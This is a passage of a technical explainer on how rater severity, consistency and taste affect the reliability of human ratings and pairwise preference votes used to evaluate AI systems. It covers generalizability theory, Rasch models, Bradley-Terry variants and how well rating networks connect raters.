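A safety team may instead compare each average with a fixed standard, such as a harm score of 4. Three lenient raters would then push many responses across the line, so severity is part of the error. The coefficient for this absolute error is the index of dependability:

Φ = σ²_i / (σ²_i + (σ²_r + σ²_e)/n_r).

In the example, the ranking coefficient is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.70/3) = 0.68 and dependability is 0.50/(0.50 + 1.00/3) = 0.60.

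If each item instead has its own three raters, some items happen to get harsh raters and others generous ones. The raters are no worse than before, but differences in their severity no longer cancel when items are compared, so the ranking coefficient falls to 0.60. Dependability stays at 0.60.

Both coefficients also depend on how much the items differ. If the item variance were 0.10 instead of 0.50, the same crossed raters would have a ranking coefficient of only 0.30. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior – and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the lowest coefficient for a set of AI models was 0.60, on safety calibration. It was low because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, which left little variation to detect, and not because the raters disagreed unusually often. For a decision about a single score, the standard error is often more useful. In the crossed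 example above, it is 0.48 points for relative error and 0.58 for absolute error.

### Decision studies

Lee and Harris distinguish the generalizability study, which estimates the variance components, from the decision study, which uses them to predict the reliability of other designs. A decision study needs no new ratings, because the analyst changes the number of raters in the formulas and recalculates.

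| Raters per item | Ranking, same raters for every item | Absolute scores, or ranking with separate raters for each item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A team that wants a reliability of 0.80 needs six raters per item for ranking in a crossed design and eight for absolute scores.

With more facets, a decision study can also show which one is most worth spending money on. NCME's example is a writing examination in which each person answers several prompts, much as an AI system does. The variance components are 0.25 for persons, 0.15 for the person-by-prompt interaction, 0.04 for the person-by-rater interaction and 0.12 for the residual. With three prompts and two raters, the ranking coefficient is 0.74. Doubling the raters would raise it to 0.78. Doubling the prompts would require the same number of ratings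 but raise it to 0.82, because people's performance varies more between prompts than their ratings vary between raters.

Real examinations show the same trade-off. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.81 for two human raters and two writing tasks, compared with 0.71 for AI raters in the same design. With only one human rater, the examination would have needed at least four prompts per task type to reach its target.

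Using separate raters can be an advantage. In NCME's example, assigning a different pair of raters to each of the three prompts raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.76. Everyone who answers a given prompt still has the same raters, so severity cancels, but each person's average now includes scores from six raters instead of two.

An attack success rate or the average score of a whole dataset requires a separate calculation. Suppose three raters each score the same 1,000 items, with the components from the first example. The standard error of the overall average is about 0.32 points, nearly all of it from having only three raters. If 100 raters instead split the 3,000 ratings equally, the standard error falls to about 0.06, but the ranking coefficient for individual items drops from 0.68 to about 0.60. A large pool is therefore better than a small crossed panel for estimating the general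 level of responses, but worse for ranking them.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies such projections to overall averages in language model evaluations, and recommends a small pilot to find where the variance comes from before settling on a design.

### AI systems as a facet

When several systems answer the same prompts, the item effect splits into a system effect, a prompt effect and an interaction between them. The interaction arises because one system may be better at coding and another at poetry. Raters can also differ in which systems they favour, which is the system-by-rater interaction, with variance σ²_sr.

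Consider the difference between systems A and B, averaged over n_p prompts and n_r raters in a crossed design. Everything that affects both systems equally cancels, including the difficulty of the prompts and the severity of the raters. The error variance of the difference is

2 × (σ²_sp/n_p + σ²_sr/n_r + σ²_e/(n_p n_r)),

where σ²_sp is the variance of the system-by-prompt interaction. More prompts reduce the first and last terms. Only more raters reduce the middle one.

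Suppose three raters score both systems on 500 prompts. Let σ²_sr be 0.06 and σ²_e be 0.70, and assume for simplicity that σ²_sp is zero. The standard error of the difference would be 0.03 points if it were calculated from the residual alone, and an observed difference of 0.2 points would look conclusive. Including the system-by-rater interaction raises the standard error to 0.20, so three other raters could easily have preferred the other system.

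The expected mean squares lead to the same conclusion:

E(MS_s) = σ²_e + n_p σ²_sr + n_p n_r σ²_s

E(MS_sr) = σ²_e + n_p σ²_sr

If the systems are equally good, σ²_s is zero and the two lines are identical. The correct test is therefore the ratio MS_s/MS_sr, which should be near 1 in that case. Dividing by the residual mean square instead would give a ratio of about 44 in this example even when the systems are equally good, because (0.70 + 500 × 0.06)/0.70 = 44. If the system-by-prompt variance is not zero and the conclusion should also hold for new prompts, the denominator becomes MS_sr + MS_sp − MS_e. With two systems and three raters, the correct test has only two degrees of freedom, so a difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors, or about 0.87 points, to be significant at the 5% level.

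A paired test over prompts, run on the raters' average scores, ignores the interaction. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a difference between systems that was highly significant under this test was not significant under the correct one.

Correcting for severity does not solve this problem. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) criticises an earlier model because it accounts for annotators' bias but not for their different preferences between systems. One of the four raters in Huang and colleagues' creativity experiment differed from the others in this way.

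If the conclusion concerns only the people who did the rating, analysts treat the raters as fixed instead of random, and the interaction does not count as error. Lee and Harris explain that fixing the raters makes their interaction with the object of measurement part of the true score, which makes the coefficients larger. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, argue that researchers should almost never do this when studying reliability, because the raters in a study, even when chosen for convenience, are usually a sample of the people who could have done the job. They point out that even the US Supreme Court changes its members. A company that wants its safety results to remain valid after its red team changes should therefore treat its raters as random.

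### Negative variance estimates

An estimated variance can be negative even though the true variance cannot. If 20 items have a rater mean square of 0.50 and a residual mean square of 0.70, the estimated rater variance is (0.50 − 0.70)/20 = −0.01. Negative estimates are common when the true variance is small. With three equally severe raters and 20 items, the estimate is negative about 62% of the time.

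Analysts usually replace a negative variance estimate with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, did so before calculating its coefficients. The timing can matter in designs with several facets, because analysts subtract the interaction estimates to get the main effects. If they set a negative interaction estimate to zero before subtracting, the estimate for systems or items will be too small. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) therefore kept negative values during the calculation and set them to zero only for reporting.

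An estimated rater variance of zero is weak evidence that raters are equally severe, especially when there are few raters. A large negative estimate may mean that the model is wrong. For example, if a labelling company requires every rater to give the same average score, this hides differences in severity. The rater mean square will then be zero and the estimated variance negative.

### Crowdworkers and divergent thinking

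Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, tested whether untrained crowdworkers could score creativity reliably. Eighty people had listed creative uses for a brick and for a knife (the Alternative Uses tasks). They had also imagined what would follow if people no longer needed sleep or were 12 inches tall (the Consequences tasks). Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated all 2,091 unique responses from 1 (very obvious) to 5 (very imaginative). The researchers then averaged each worker's ratings for each person on each prompt, so their results concern the creativity of people rather than of single responses.

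| Source of variance | Alternative Uses | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 24.4% | 11.0% |
| Rater | 26.6% | 56.9% |
| Prompt | 10.2% | 0% |
| Person by prompt | 20.4% | 14.2% |
| Person by rater | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Rater by prompt | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Residual | 14.1% | 14.2% |

The small person-by-rater components show that the workers largely agreed about which people were more creative, but their overall scoring levels differed widely. With three raters and two prompts, the ranking coefficient was 0.65 and dependability was 0.47 for Alternative Uses, compared with 0.52 and 0.27 for Consequences.

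Rater severity accounts for almost all of the gap on the Consequences tasks. On Alternative Uses, it accounts for about 60% of the additional error, and most of the rest comes from the prompts, because responses to the knife prompt received higher scores than responses to the brick prompt.

More raters would not have made the Alternative Uses ranking very reliable, because adding raters does not reduce the person-by-prompt interaction. With two prompts, the coefficient is at most 0.71 even with unlimited raters. Hass and colleagues concluded that four prompts and three raters would be enough, but their variance components give a coefficient of 0.79, just under their target of 0.80.

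They also asked three other workers to give one overall rating to each person's whole list of ideas. For Consequences, dependability was again 0.27, but this time mainly because of the residual, which accounted for 75.9% of the variance, while raters accounted for only 11.5%. If the severities were known exactly, removing them would raise dependability from 0.27 to 0.51 for the detailed ratings but only to 0.32 for the overall ratings. This difference is not visible in the coefficient alone, which is why ten Hove and colleagues ask researchers to report every variance component.

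Hass and colleagues did not consider the low dependability a problem because most psychological studies only compare people with one another, but that reasoning does not apply to absolute figures. The size of the rater component is also uncertain because each set of ratings came from just three workers.

### Raters who partly overlap

The mean-square formulas require balanced data. When raters score different items, an item's average depends partly on who scored it, and the formulas no longer hold. Analysts then fit a mixed model, which has the same equation but assumes that the item effects, rater effects and residuals come from normal distributions. Maximum likelihood uses only the observed ratings and finds the variances that make them most probable.

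Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025), in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, tested this approach on 48,000 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 30 or 200 subjects, and each subject received two or three ratings from a pool of 3, 5 or 10 raters, so up to 80% of the possible ratings were missing. The mixed model estimated both coefficients accurately in every condition, usually within seconds. An analysis of variance that treated each subject as having different raters consistently underestimated the ranking coefficient. When the true rater variance was close to zero, the mixed model overestimated that variance by up to 200%, but this hardly affected the coefficients.

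Some AI datasets, such as MultiPref, are much sparser than that. The simulations also assigned raters at random. If experts receive the hardest prompts, or if raters choose their own tasks, differences between items may appear in a mixed model's estimates as differences in severity.

Estimating the components is only half of the task, because the ranking coefficient must also reflect how far the raters overlap. Putka, Le and colleagues (2008), in *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research*, proposed a coefficient for any mixture of crossing and nesting:

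G(q,k) = σ²_i / (σ²_i + q σ²_r + σ²_e/k).

Here k is the number of raters per item, or its harmonic mean if the number varies. The multiplier q determines how much of the rater variance affects the ranking. If two items have k raters each and share c of them, the shared raters' severities cancel, and severity adds 2σ²_r(1/k − c/k²) to the variance of the difference between the two items' averages. The term qσ²_r is half that amount, averaged over all pairs of items. In a crossed design c equals k, so q is 0. In a nested design c is 0, so q is 1/k and the ranking coefficient equals dependability.

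In *Preliminary testing of the reliability and feasibility of SAGE*, Makkar, Williamson and colleagues (2017) used the coefficient in a study where nine experts scored 60 interviews about the use of research in health policy. Three experts scored each interview, and each expert scored 20 interviews, so q is about 0.23. With the variance components from the worked example, this design would have a ranking coefficient of 0.62, between 0.68 for the crossed design and 0.60 for the nested design.

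If raters receive items at random from a pool of R people, q is approximately 1/k − 1/R. For four raters per item and a pool of 227, as in MultiPref, q is 0.246, compared with 0.25 for full nesting. When a large pool labels a dataset, raw averages are therefore almost as exposed to severity as if every item had its own raters. This explains why *Estimating Variance Components from Sparse Data Matrices in Large-Scale Educational Assessments* (DeMars, 2015) found that treating sparsely crossed raters as nested caused little bias in large testing programmes. However, treating them as nested merges the rater variance with the residual, so nobody can tell how much a severity correction might help.

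### G theory and the many-facet Rasch model

The variance of severities and the severities themselves are useful for different decisions. In the worked example, G theory shows that two raters drawn at random typically differ by about 0.6 points, and that severity will lower reliability by 0.08 if each item has its own raters. An MFRM analysis of suitable data would identify rater 14 as the harsh one and adjust that rater's scores.

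Linacre, in *Generalizability Theory*, associates G theory with seeing raters as interchangeable machines and the MFRM with seeing them as independent experts. Analysts using G theory address severity by training raters or adding more of them until the raw scores are trustworthy, while those using the MFRM accept that raters differ in severity and correct for it.

Supporters of the MFRM have a strong case when the ratings already exist. Knowing that severity varies does not correct the score of a response that happened to get two harsh raters. They also object that G theory treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, and a rater's severity as the same number of points everywhere on the scale. In the Rasch model, the gap in points between two raters shrinks near the ends of the scale. In a G theory analysis, part of that pattern goes into the residual, where it looks like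 disagreement or noise.

G theory is better for planning a study or drawing conclusions that extend to new raters. It includes disagreements between raters in the error, while an MFRM without interaction terms leaves them out. In the example with three raters and 500 prompts, such an MFRM could adjust perfectly for severity and still imply a standard error near 0.03 points for the difference between the systems, even though the standard error for new raters is 0.20. G theory can also handle raters nested within separate groups, as Linacre notes, whereas Facets needs some overlap or common items. In a nested design, though, G theory gives only the reliability of the unadjusted scores.

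The estimated rater variance is easier to interpret than the separation reliability that Facets reports for raters. Unlike the reliability, it does not grow with the amount of data, and its square root is in points on the rating scale.

Generalizability theory and many-facet Rasch measurement (MFRM) have moved closer together mathematically. Mixed models and Bayesian MFRMs can both estimate each rater's severity and how much severity varies across raters. Ten Hove and colleagues also point to mixed models with a logit link, which treat ratings as ordered categories and still produce variance components. A labelling team could therefore use a crossed pilot to decide how many raters and prompts to pay for, then fit a Rasch model to the full set of labels to correct individual scores. The correction may not make those scores more accurate if the labels are too sparse to estimate each rater's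 severity well. Researchers can check those estimates directly only in simulations, where they know the true severities.

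## What severity becomes when raters choose between two responses

When a rater picks the better of two responses instead of scoring them, severity has no effect on the choice if the rater is equally severe towards both.

### Why severity cancels

Suppose that rater r compares responses a and b. As in the many-facet Rasch model, the rater values each response at its quality minus the rater's severity: θ_a − ρ_r for a and θ_b − ρ_r for b. Each impression also contains some random error, and the rater picks whichever response seems better. Apart from the errors, the difference between the two values is

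(θ_a − ρ_r) − (θ_b − ρ_r) = θ_a − θ_b.

If the difference between the errors follows a logistic distribution, which closely resembles a normal one, the log-odds of choosing a are

log(P(a) / P(b)) = θ_a − θ_b.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, a harsh rater and a generous rater both choose response a 73% of the time when it is one logit better than the other. Leaderboards usually multiply the logits by about 174 to get ratings that look like chess ratings. *RSI Arena* (2026) explains that when two models are 100 points apart on this scale, voters should prefer the higher-rated one 64% of the time.

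In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood will overrate both of the handwriting samples being compared. He treated the mood as a correlation between the two errors, but assumed in his own analyses that the correlation was zero. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, showed why that assumption worked. If each judge has a severity term, it cancels out when the judge compares two samples, leaving no correlation to model.

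Andrich also showed that yes–no ratings lead to the same equation by another route. Suppose one rater judges separately whether a and b are acceptable. In the Rasch model, the odds of "yes to a, no to b" against "no to a, yes to b" are

e^(θ_a − ρ_r) / e^(θ_b − ρ_r) = e^(θ_a − θ_b),

exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. Separate ratings reveal an order only when the two answers differ, however. A rater 3 logits more severe than average would reject both of two responses with qualities of 1 and 0.5 about 81% of the time. Asked to choose between them, the same rater would still favour the better one at the usual rate.

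As evidence that the two methods agree, Andrich cites a study by Wainer, Fairbank and Hough of events that force people to change their lives. After the zero point and unit were adjusted, the events' values estimated from direct responses in four communities matched those from paired comparisons by two groups of students. The paired comparisons covered only five events. Andrich adds that independence from the choice of raters is a hypothesis to check in each dataset, ideally with groups of raters that differ systematically.

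### Consistency, position and taste

Centrality also disappears, because the rater has no middle category to retreat to. Three other rater effects remain:

log(P(a) / P(b)) = β_r(θ_a − θ_b) + π_r x + (u_ra − u_rb).

The slope β_r is the rater's consistency. The position term π_r is the rater's preference for whichever response comes first, with x equal to 1 if a is first and −1 if b is first. The taste terms u_ra and u_rb are how much the rater likes each response beyond its general quality. The table shows how these effects, and a readiness to declare ties, change the result when a is one logit better than b.

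| Rater | Chooses a | Tie | Chooses b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any severity, no other effects | 73% | – | 27% |
| Half the usual consistency (β_r = 0.5) | 62% | – | 38% |
| Prefers the first position by 0.5 logits, and b comes first | 62% | – | 38% |
| Likes b's style 1.5 logits more than a's | 38% | – | 62% |
| Declares a tie if the difference seems smaller than 1 logit | 50% | 38% | 12% |

Consistency here is the size of the quality gap between the two responses relative to the rater's random error, not how widely the rater spreads scores over a scale. A rater who scores the responses 20 and 90 and another who scores them 50 and 60 may choose between them equally reliably.

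Showing each pair in a random order prevents position bias from favouring one system, but the biased votes are still not fully informative. A rater with a position preference of 2 logits would choose the better response in the table 95% of the time when it came first and 27% when it came second. The average, 61%, looks like low consistency. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) instead describes this kind of rater as judging quality on some comparisons and letting position or another irrelevant feature decide the rest. The language models that sometimes stand in for human raters are more prone to position bias than people are. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which randomised the order of four responses, one type of simulated user ranked the first response best in 44.9% of trials and the last response best in 7.2%, a far stronger bias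 than human participants had.

Taste is harder to remove because it may be a legitimate difference of opinion. A rater who dislikes bullet points, for example, is harsher on system A alone. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, BARP, that gives each rater one bias towards a group of items. The bias cancels if both responses belong to the group but affects the choice if only one does. Arena's leaderboard includes similar terms for length and formatting, but their values are the same for every voter. In generalizability theory's terms, having raters choose between responses removes the rater variance but leaves the system-by-rater interaction, so comparing systems still requires many raters.

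The Bradley–Terry model can also fail because one quality score per system is too simple. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested corrections for similarity and shared lineage on Arena votes. These corrections improved predictions 4 to 20 times as much for votes between related models as for votes overall.

### Ties and degrees of preference

A tie button introduces a new kind of strictness, which concerns differences instead of quality. Let t_r be the smallest perceived difference that rater r will act on, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967,

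P(a) = σ(θ_a − θ_b − t_r) and P(b) = σ(θ_b − θ_a − t_r),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The original model has one threshold for everyone. Giving each rater their own shows what happens if an analyst simply discards ties. The tie-prone rater in the table above chose a in 81% of their decisive votes, compared with 73% for someone who never declares a tie, and so looks more discerning.

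Roger Davidson's 1970 model avoids this. It makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains. The three probabilities are then in the proportions

P(a) : tie : P(b) = e^((θ_a − θ_b)/2) : ν_r : e^(−(θ_a − θ_b)/2),

where ν_r is the rater's readiness to declare a tie. Dividing P(a) by P(b) removes ν_r, so the share of decisive votes stays at 73%. Only data can show which model describes a group of raters better.

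Leaderboards have often counted a tie as half a win for each side, a practice that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) replaces with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. All these methods treat a tie as evidence that the systems are close in ability. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions this assumption, reporting that in a sample of 3,000 Arena battles, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Two models of very different ability can tie on an easy factual question, such as the capital of France, because both answer it correctly.

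Some forms also ask whether the preferred response is "slightly" or "much" better. Let c_r be the perceived difference at which a rater switches to "much". If response a is 0.5 logits better, a rater with a c_r of 0.5 and a rater with a c_r of 2 both choose it 62% of the time, but the first says "much better" about either response in 77% of comparisons and the second in 26%. A developer who gives "much better" extra weight in training therefore gives the first rater more influence. These answers are ordered categories, and Alan Agresti discussed how to analyse such comparisons in a 1992 paper cited in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026). With enough data, an analyst can estimate c_r for each rater, just as the MFRM estimates rater-specific thresholds.

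### The "both are bad" option

A vote that both responses are bad compares each response with a standard, so the rater's severity no longer cancels out. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) assume that a voter rejects both responses if even the better one seems to fall below the voter's threshold.

Suppose that the two responses have qualities of 1 and 0.5 and that the rater judges each independently. A rater with a severity of −1 rejects both 2% of the time, compared with 10% for a severity of 0 and 31% for a severity of 1. Counting these votes as ties, as *Video2World* (2026) does when it measures agreement between raters, makes the comparison depend on the rater's severity. If the better response wins 62% of decisive votes and each tie counts as half a win, it scores 62% with the most lenient of these raters and 58% with the most severe.

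Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked for such a change in 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. The rise was 1.57 points a month after they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts and the length of the conversation. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell in 2023 but did not change in 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13), when voters cast 92% of these votes.

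A change in who votes could not explain the whole rise. The share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter, identified by network address, and by 2.30 within the same voter judging the same pair. New voters' first votes were also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they joined. The votes cannot show whether people raised their standards or noticed more flaws. In theory, the ranking could also change as standards rise, because the pairs that a stricter voter rejects may differ from those that remain.

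### Preference pairs built from scores

Developers can also create preference pairs from existing scores by treating the higher-scored response as the preferred one. If different raters gave the two scores, their severities do not cancel. Let rater 1 judge a and rater 2 judge b, each answering yes or no to whether the response is acceptable. Among the pairs with one yes and one no, the log-odds that a is the preferred response are

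(θ_a − ρ_1) − (θ_b − ρ_2) = (θ_a − θ_b) − (ρ_1 − ρ_2).

Suppose that a is 0.5 logits better than b and that one rater is 1.5 logits more severe than the other.

| Who judges the responses | Log-odds in favour of a | Pairs that favour a |
|---|---|---|
| One rater judges both | 0.5 | 62% |
| Severe rater judges a, lenient rater judges b | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 | 27% |
| Lenient rater judges a, severe rater judges b | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 | 88% |

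In the middle row, nearly three-quarters of the pairs favour the worse response. The same happens with finer scores. On the 0 to 2 scale used for the MFRM, a would average 0.79 with a quality of 0.25 and a rater severity of 0.75, while b would average 1.21 with a quality of −0.25 and a rater severity of −0.75.

Random assignment makes the errors partly offset each other. With those qualities and severities, about 60% of the yes–no pairs would favour a if both assignments were equally common. But if severe raters rated most of one system's responses, a reward model trained on the pairs would learn to score the other system's responses higher.

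Pairing only scores from the same rater avoids the problem, provided that the rater's severity did not drift between them. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, checked this on real data by fitting a separate offset and slope for each of 1,394 raters who had scored responses from 0 to 100. This reduced the typical error in predicting a rater's scores by 8.6% compared with using one line for everyone. The predictions put 68.3% of pairs in the right order either way, because adding a constant to a rater's scores, or stretching them, does not change their order. When no rater has scored both responses, the analyst has to adjust for severity before forming the pair. In the middle row, adding back the 1.5-logit difference restores the correct gap of 0.5.

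### Crowd-BT, am-ELO and BoRaEM

Models of crowdsourced choices usually add a parameter for each annotator's reliability. They have none for severity, since choices contain no information about it.

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, assumes that annotator r agrees with the true preference with probability η_r:

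P(a) = η_r σ(θ_a − θ_b) + (1 − η_r) σ(θ_b − θ_a).

An η_r of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0.5 means random answers, and 0 means the annotator reverses the order. Unlike a low slope, a low η_r produces mistakes even on obvious pairs. If a is 4 logits better, an annotator with η_r = 0.8 chooses it 79% of the time, while one with a slope of 0.5 chooses it 88% of the time. Crowd-BT therefore suits inattentive annotators, and a slope suits those who have trouble with close calls.

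Chen, Bennett and colleagues asked 624 annotators which of two passages was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, against 68.2% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. The gains were larger in simulations with less reliable annotators, such as 86.9% against 80.0%. But when most simulated annotators were wrong more often than right, Crowd-BT, which initially treated all annotators as reliable, got only 11% of pairs right. Testing each annotator on five pairs with known answers raised this to 90%.

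*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the slope β_r to Arena votes. Reversing the sign of every slope and every quality leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the votes alone cannot determine which end of the ranking is the top. The paper therefore requires the slopes to add up to 1, which in effect assumes that most annotators are sensible. Without this constraint, five runs on the same data produced two rankings in one direction and three in the reverse.

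Liu and colleagues began with 33,000 conversations from 13,000 network addresses. After they removed everyone with fewer than 50 votes, 42 annotators and 4,321 votes remained. The slopes raised the accuracy of predicted votes, measured by AUC, from 0.750 to 0.758, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some annotators' votes, inconsistency in the rankings fell to about 30% of its level without the slopes, and nearly all the corrupted annotators received negative slopes.

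BoRaEM, a method Shejole and colleagues published in August 2026, uses the same slope but limits it to values from −1 to 1 and estimates it faster. On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, it ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. The face dataset already excluded workers who had failed easy test questions, which left little for a reliability parameter to correct. On a version of the reading data, BoRaEM scored 69.6% against the plain model's 68.0%, slightly behind Crowd-BT. Its clear advantage over the plain model came when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce.

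These results support using annotator slopes to protect against spam more than to refine careful labels. Like the consistency parameter in a generalized Rasch model, a slope can also penalise a thoughtful rater with unusual taste. Consistency is also not necessarily a stable trait. Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict annotators' inconsistency from their demographic or psychological characteristics, and concluded that it arises from the combination of a person and a topic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, criticises using one fixed number per annotator and describes newer models in which reliability varies with context.

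### Choices or scores?

Having raters choose between two responses removes the effect of their severity without estimating it, even when each rater labels only one pair. This helps most in sparse designs. In a crossed design, where every rater scores every response, scores compare responses just as fairly and also record how good they are. People generally find choosing easier than scoring and do it more consistently, according to *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025). *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) found pairwise choices more robust to inattentive raters than a majority vote on separate labels.

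Asking raters to choose between responses also has drawbacks. A hundred responses form 4,950 possible pairs, and although raters don't need to compare them all, the comparisons must link the responses together. If every response in one group beats every response it is compared with from another group, the plain Bradley–Terry model has no finite estimate of the gap between the groups. Chen, Bennett and colleagues solve this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real one.

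Choosing between two responses also hides their absolute quality, which is the greater loss. Adding 1 to the quality of every response leaves every choice probability unchanged, so two excellent systems and two terrible ones can produce identical votes. This is a serious limitation for red teaming, because picking the more harmful of two outputs helps to rank attacks but does not show whether either attack succeeded. Scores estimated from choices have an arbitrary scale, as *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes, and need outside information to tie them to a meaningful standard.

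On Arena, relative votes showed large progress that absolute votes did not. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both responses in 20.6% of battles at the end of the period, compared with 19.4% at the start, because they had become stricter as the models improved.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest making raters choose between the responses and separately judge whether they are acceptable. For most preference labelling this seems worth the extra click. The choice gives a ranking free of severity, and the acceptability question keeps the information needed for a safety threshold or a success rate. But the acceptability answers are ordinary yes–no ratings that still depend on each rater's severity, and adjusting them requires a way to compare raters who may have judged few of the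 same responses.

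## Putting raters with few items in common on one scale

The simplest way to compare two raters' severity is to compare their scores on the items both have rated. Raters with no items in common may still be comparable through other raters. For example, if B scores 0.5 points lower than A on the items they share, and C scores 0.3 points lower than B on the items those two share, then C is probably about 0.8 points more severe than A.

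### Ratings as a network

The overlap is easiest to see as a network, with a point for each rater and each item, and a line for each rating. The network is connected if every point can be reached from every other by following the lines. Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, analyse experiments with the same kind of network, replacing raters with treatments (such as fertilisers) and items with blocks (such as fields).

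Suppose that raters A and B score only items 1 to 50, while C and D score only items 51 to 100. In the many-facet Rasch model (MFRM), the probability of each rating depends on quality minus severity. Now add any constant c to the qualities of items 51 to 100 and to the severities of C and D:

(θ_i + c) − (ρ_r + c) = θ_i − ρ_r.

Changing c does not change the probability of any rating in the second group, and no rating involves both groups, so the likelihood is the same for every value of c. No number of additional ratings within the groups would help estimate c. A single rating of item 1 by rater C would give some information about c, because its probability depends on θ_1 − (ρ_C + c).

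Each separate group therefore needs its own zero point, and software may supply an arbitrary one. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, part of the manual for the Facets program, gives an example in which one student has an estimated ability of 0.09 logits and a student in another group has −0.45. The 0.54-logit gap between them is meaningless, although comparisons within each group remain sound.

Many designs divide raters into groups that share no items. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* describes medical examinations that run several parallel circuits, each with its own students and examiners. A labelling project has the same structure if it sends English responses to one contractor and Hindi responses to another. Such groups can also form by accident. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that raters who are supposed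 to change partners every session may stay with the same partner.

### Testing for connectivity

To test whether a dataset is connected, an analyst can start a list with any rater and add every item that person scored. The analyst then adds everyone else who scored those items, then everything those people scored, and continues until the list stops growing. If any rater or item is missing from the list, the network is disconnected, and repeating the procedure on the remainder finds the other groups.

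An equivalent test uses the network's Laplacian matrix. Each diagonal entry is the number of lines at a point, and every other entry is minus the number of lines between two points. Bailey and Cameron prove that the number of zero eigenvalues of this matrix equals the number of separate groups in the network.

Adding a facet, such as the version of the labelling guidelines, requires a stricter check that the ratings are connected. Suppose a team revises its guidelines, and the same raters score 100 responses under the old version and the next 100 under the new one. The raters connect all 200 responses, but if the later scores are lower, nobody can tell whether the responses were worse or the new guidelines stricter. For data with three facets, Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration* places two ratings in the same group only when they match on two of the facets, such as the same rater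 and the same person.

Adding a term for the system that wrote each response causes a similar problem if every response already has its own quality term. Raising the system's term by 1 and lowering the quality of all its responses by 1 leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried including the system as a facet in their analysis of summaries, but could not estimate the model because of identification problems. One solution is to leave out the system term and average the estimated qualities of each system's responses afterwards.

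The test should use exactly the ratings that will go into the model, because filtering can split a connected network into separate groups. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a British examination for physicians, and the full dataset was connected. When the researchers kept only two neighbouring rounds, the data split into 19 groups. Restricting a labelling dataset to one month or one topic could have the same effect.

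Raters can be connected even if no two of them rate the same item. Linacre (1997), in *Judging Plans and Facets*, describes a plan in which 32 people each write three essays and 12 judges mark eight essays each. Only one judge marks each essay, but each writer's essays go to three different judges, so the writers connect the judges. This takes 96 ratings, compared with 1,152 if every judge marked every essay. The plan assumes that a writer's ability is the same on all three essays, apart from the difficulty of each essay type. AI systems could connect raters in the same way, but the system-by-prompt interaction would add error to the severity estimates.

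### Connection without precision

A connected network guarantees only that the severities are comparable in principle. In the additive model, where a score is quality minus severity plus random error, let the errors be independent with variance σ². When two raters score the same item and one score is subtracted from the other, the quality cancels out. What remains is the difference in severity plus two errors, with a total variance of 2σ². Averaging over m shared items gives

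variance of the estimated severity difference = 2σ²/m.

With σ = 1, the standard error is 1.41 points for one shared item, 0.45 for ten and 0.14 for a hundred. A rater's scores for items that nobody else saw add nothing to this comparison unless the analyst assumes something about item quality.

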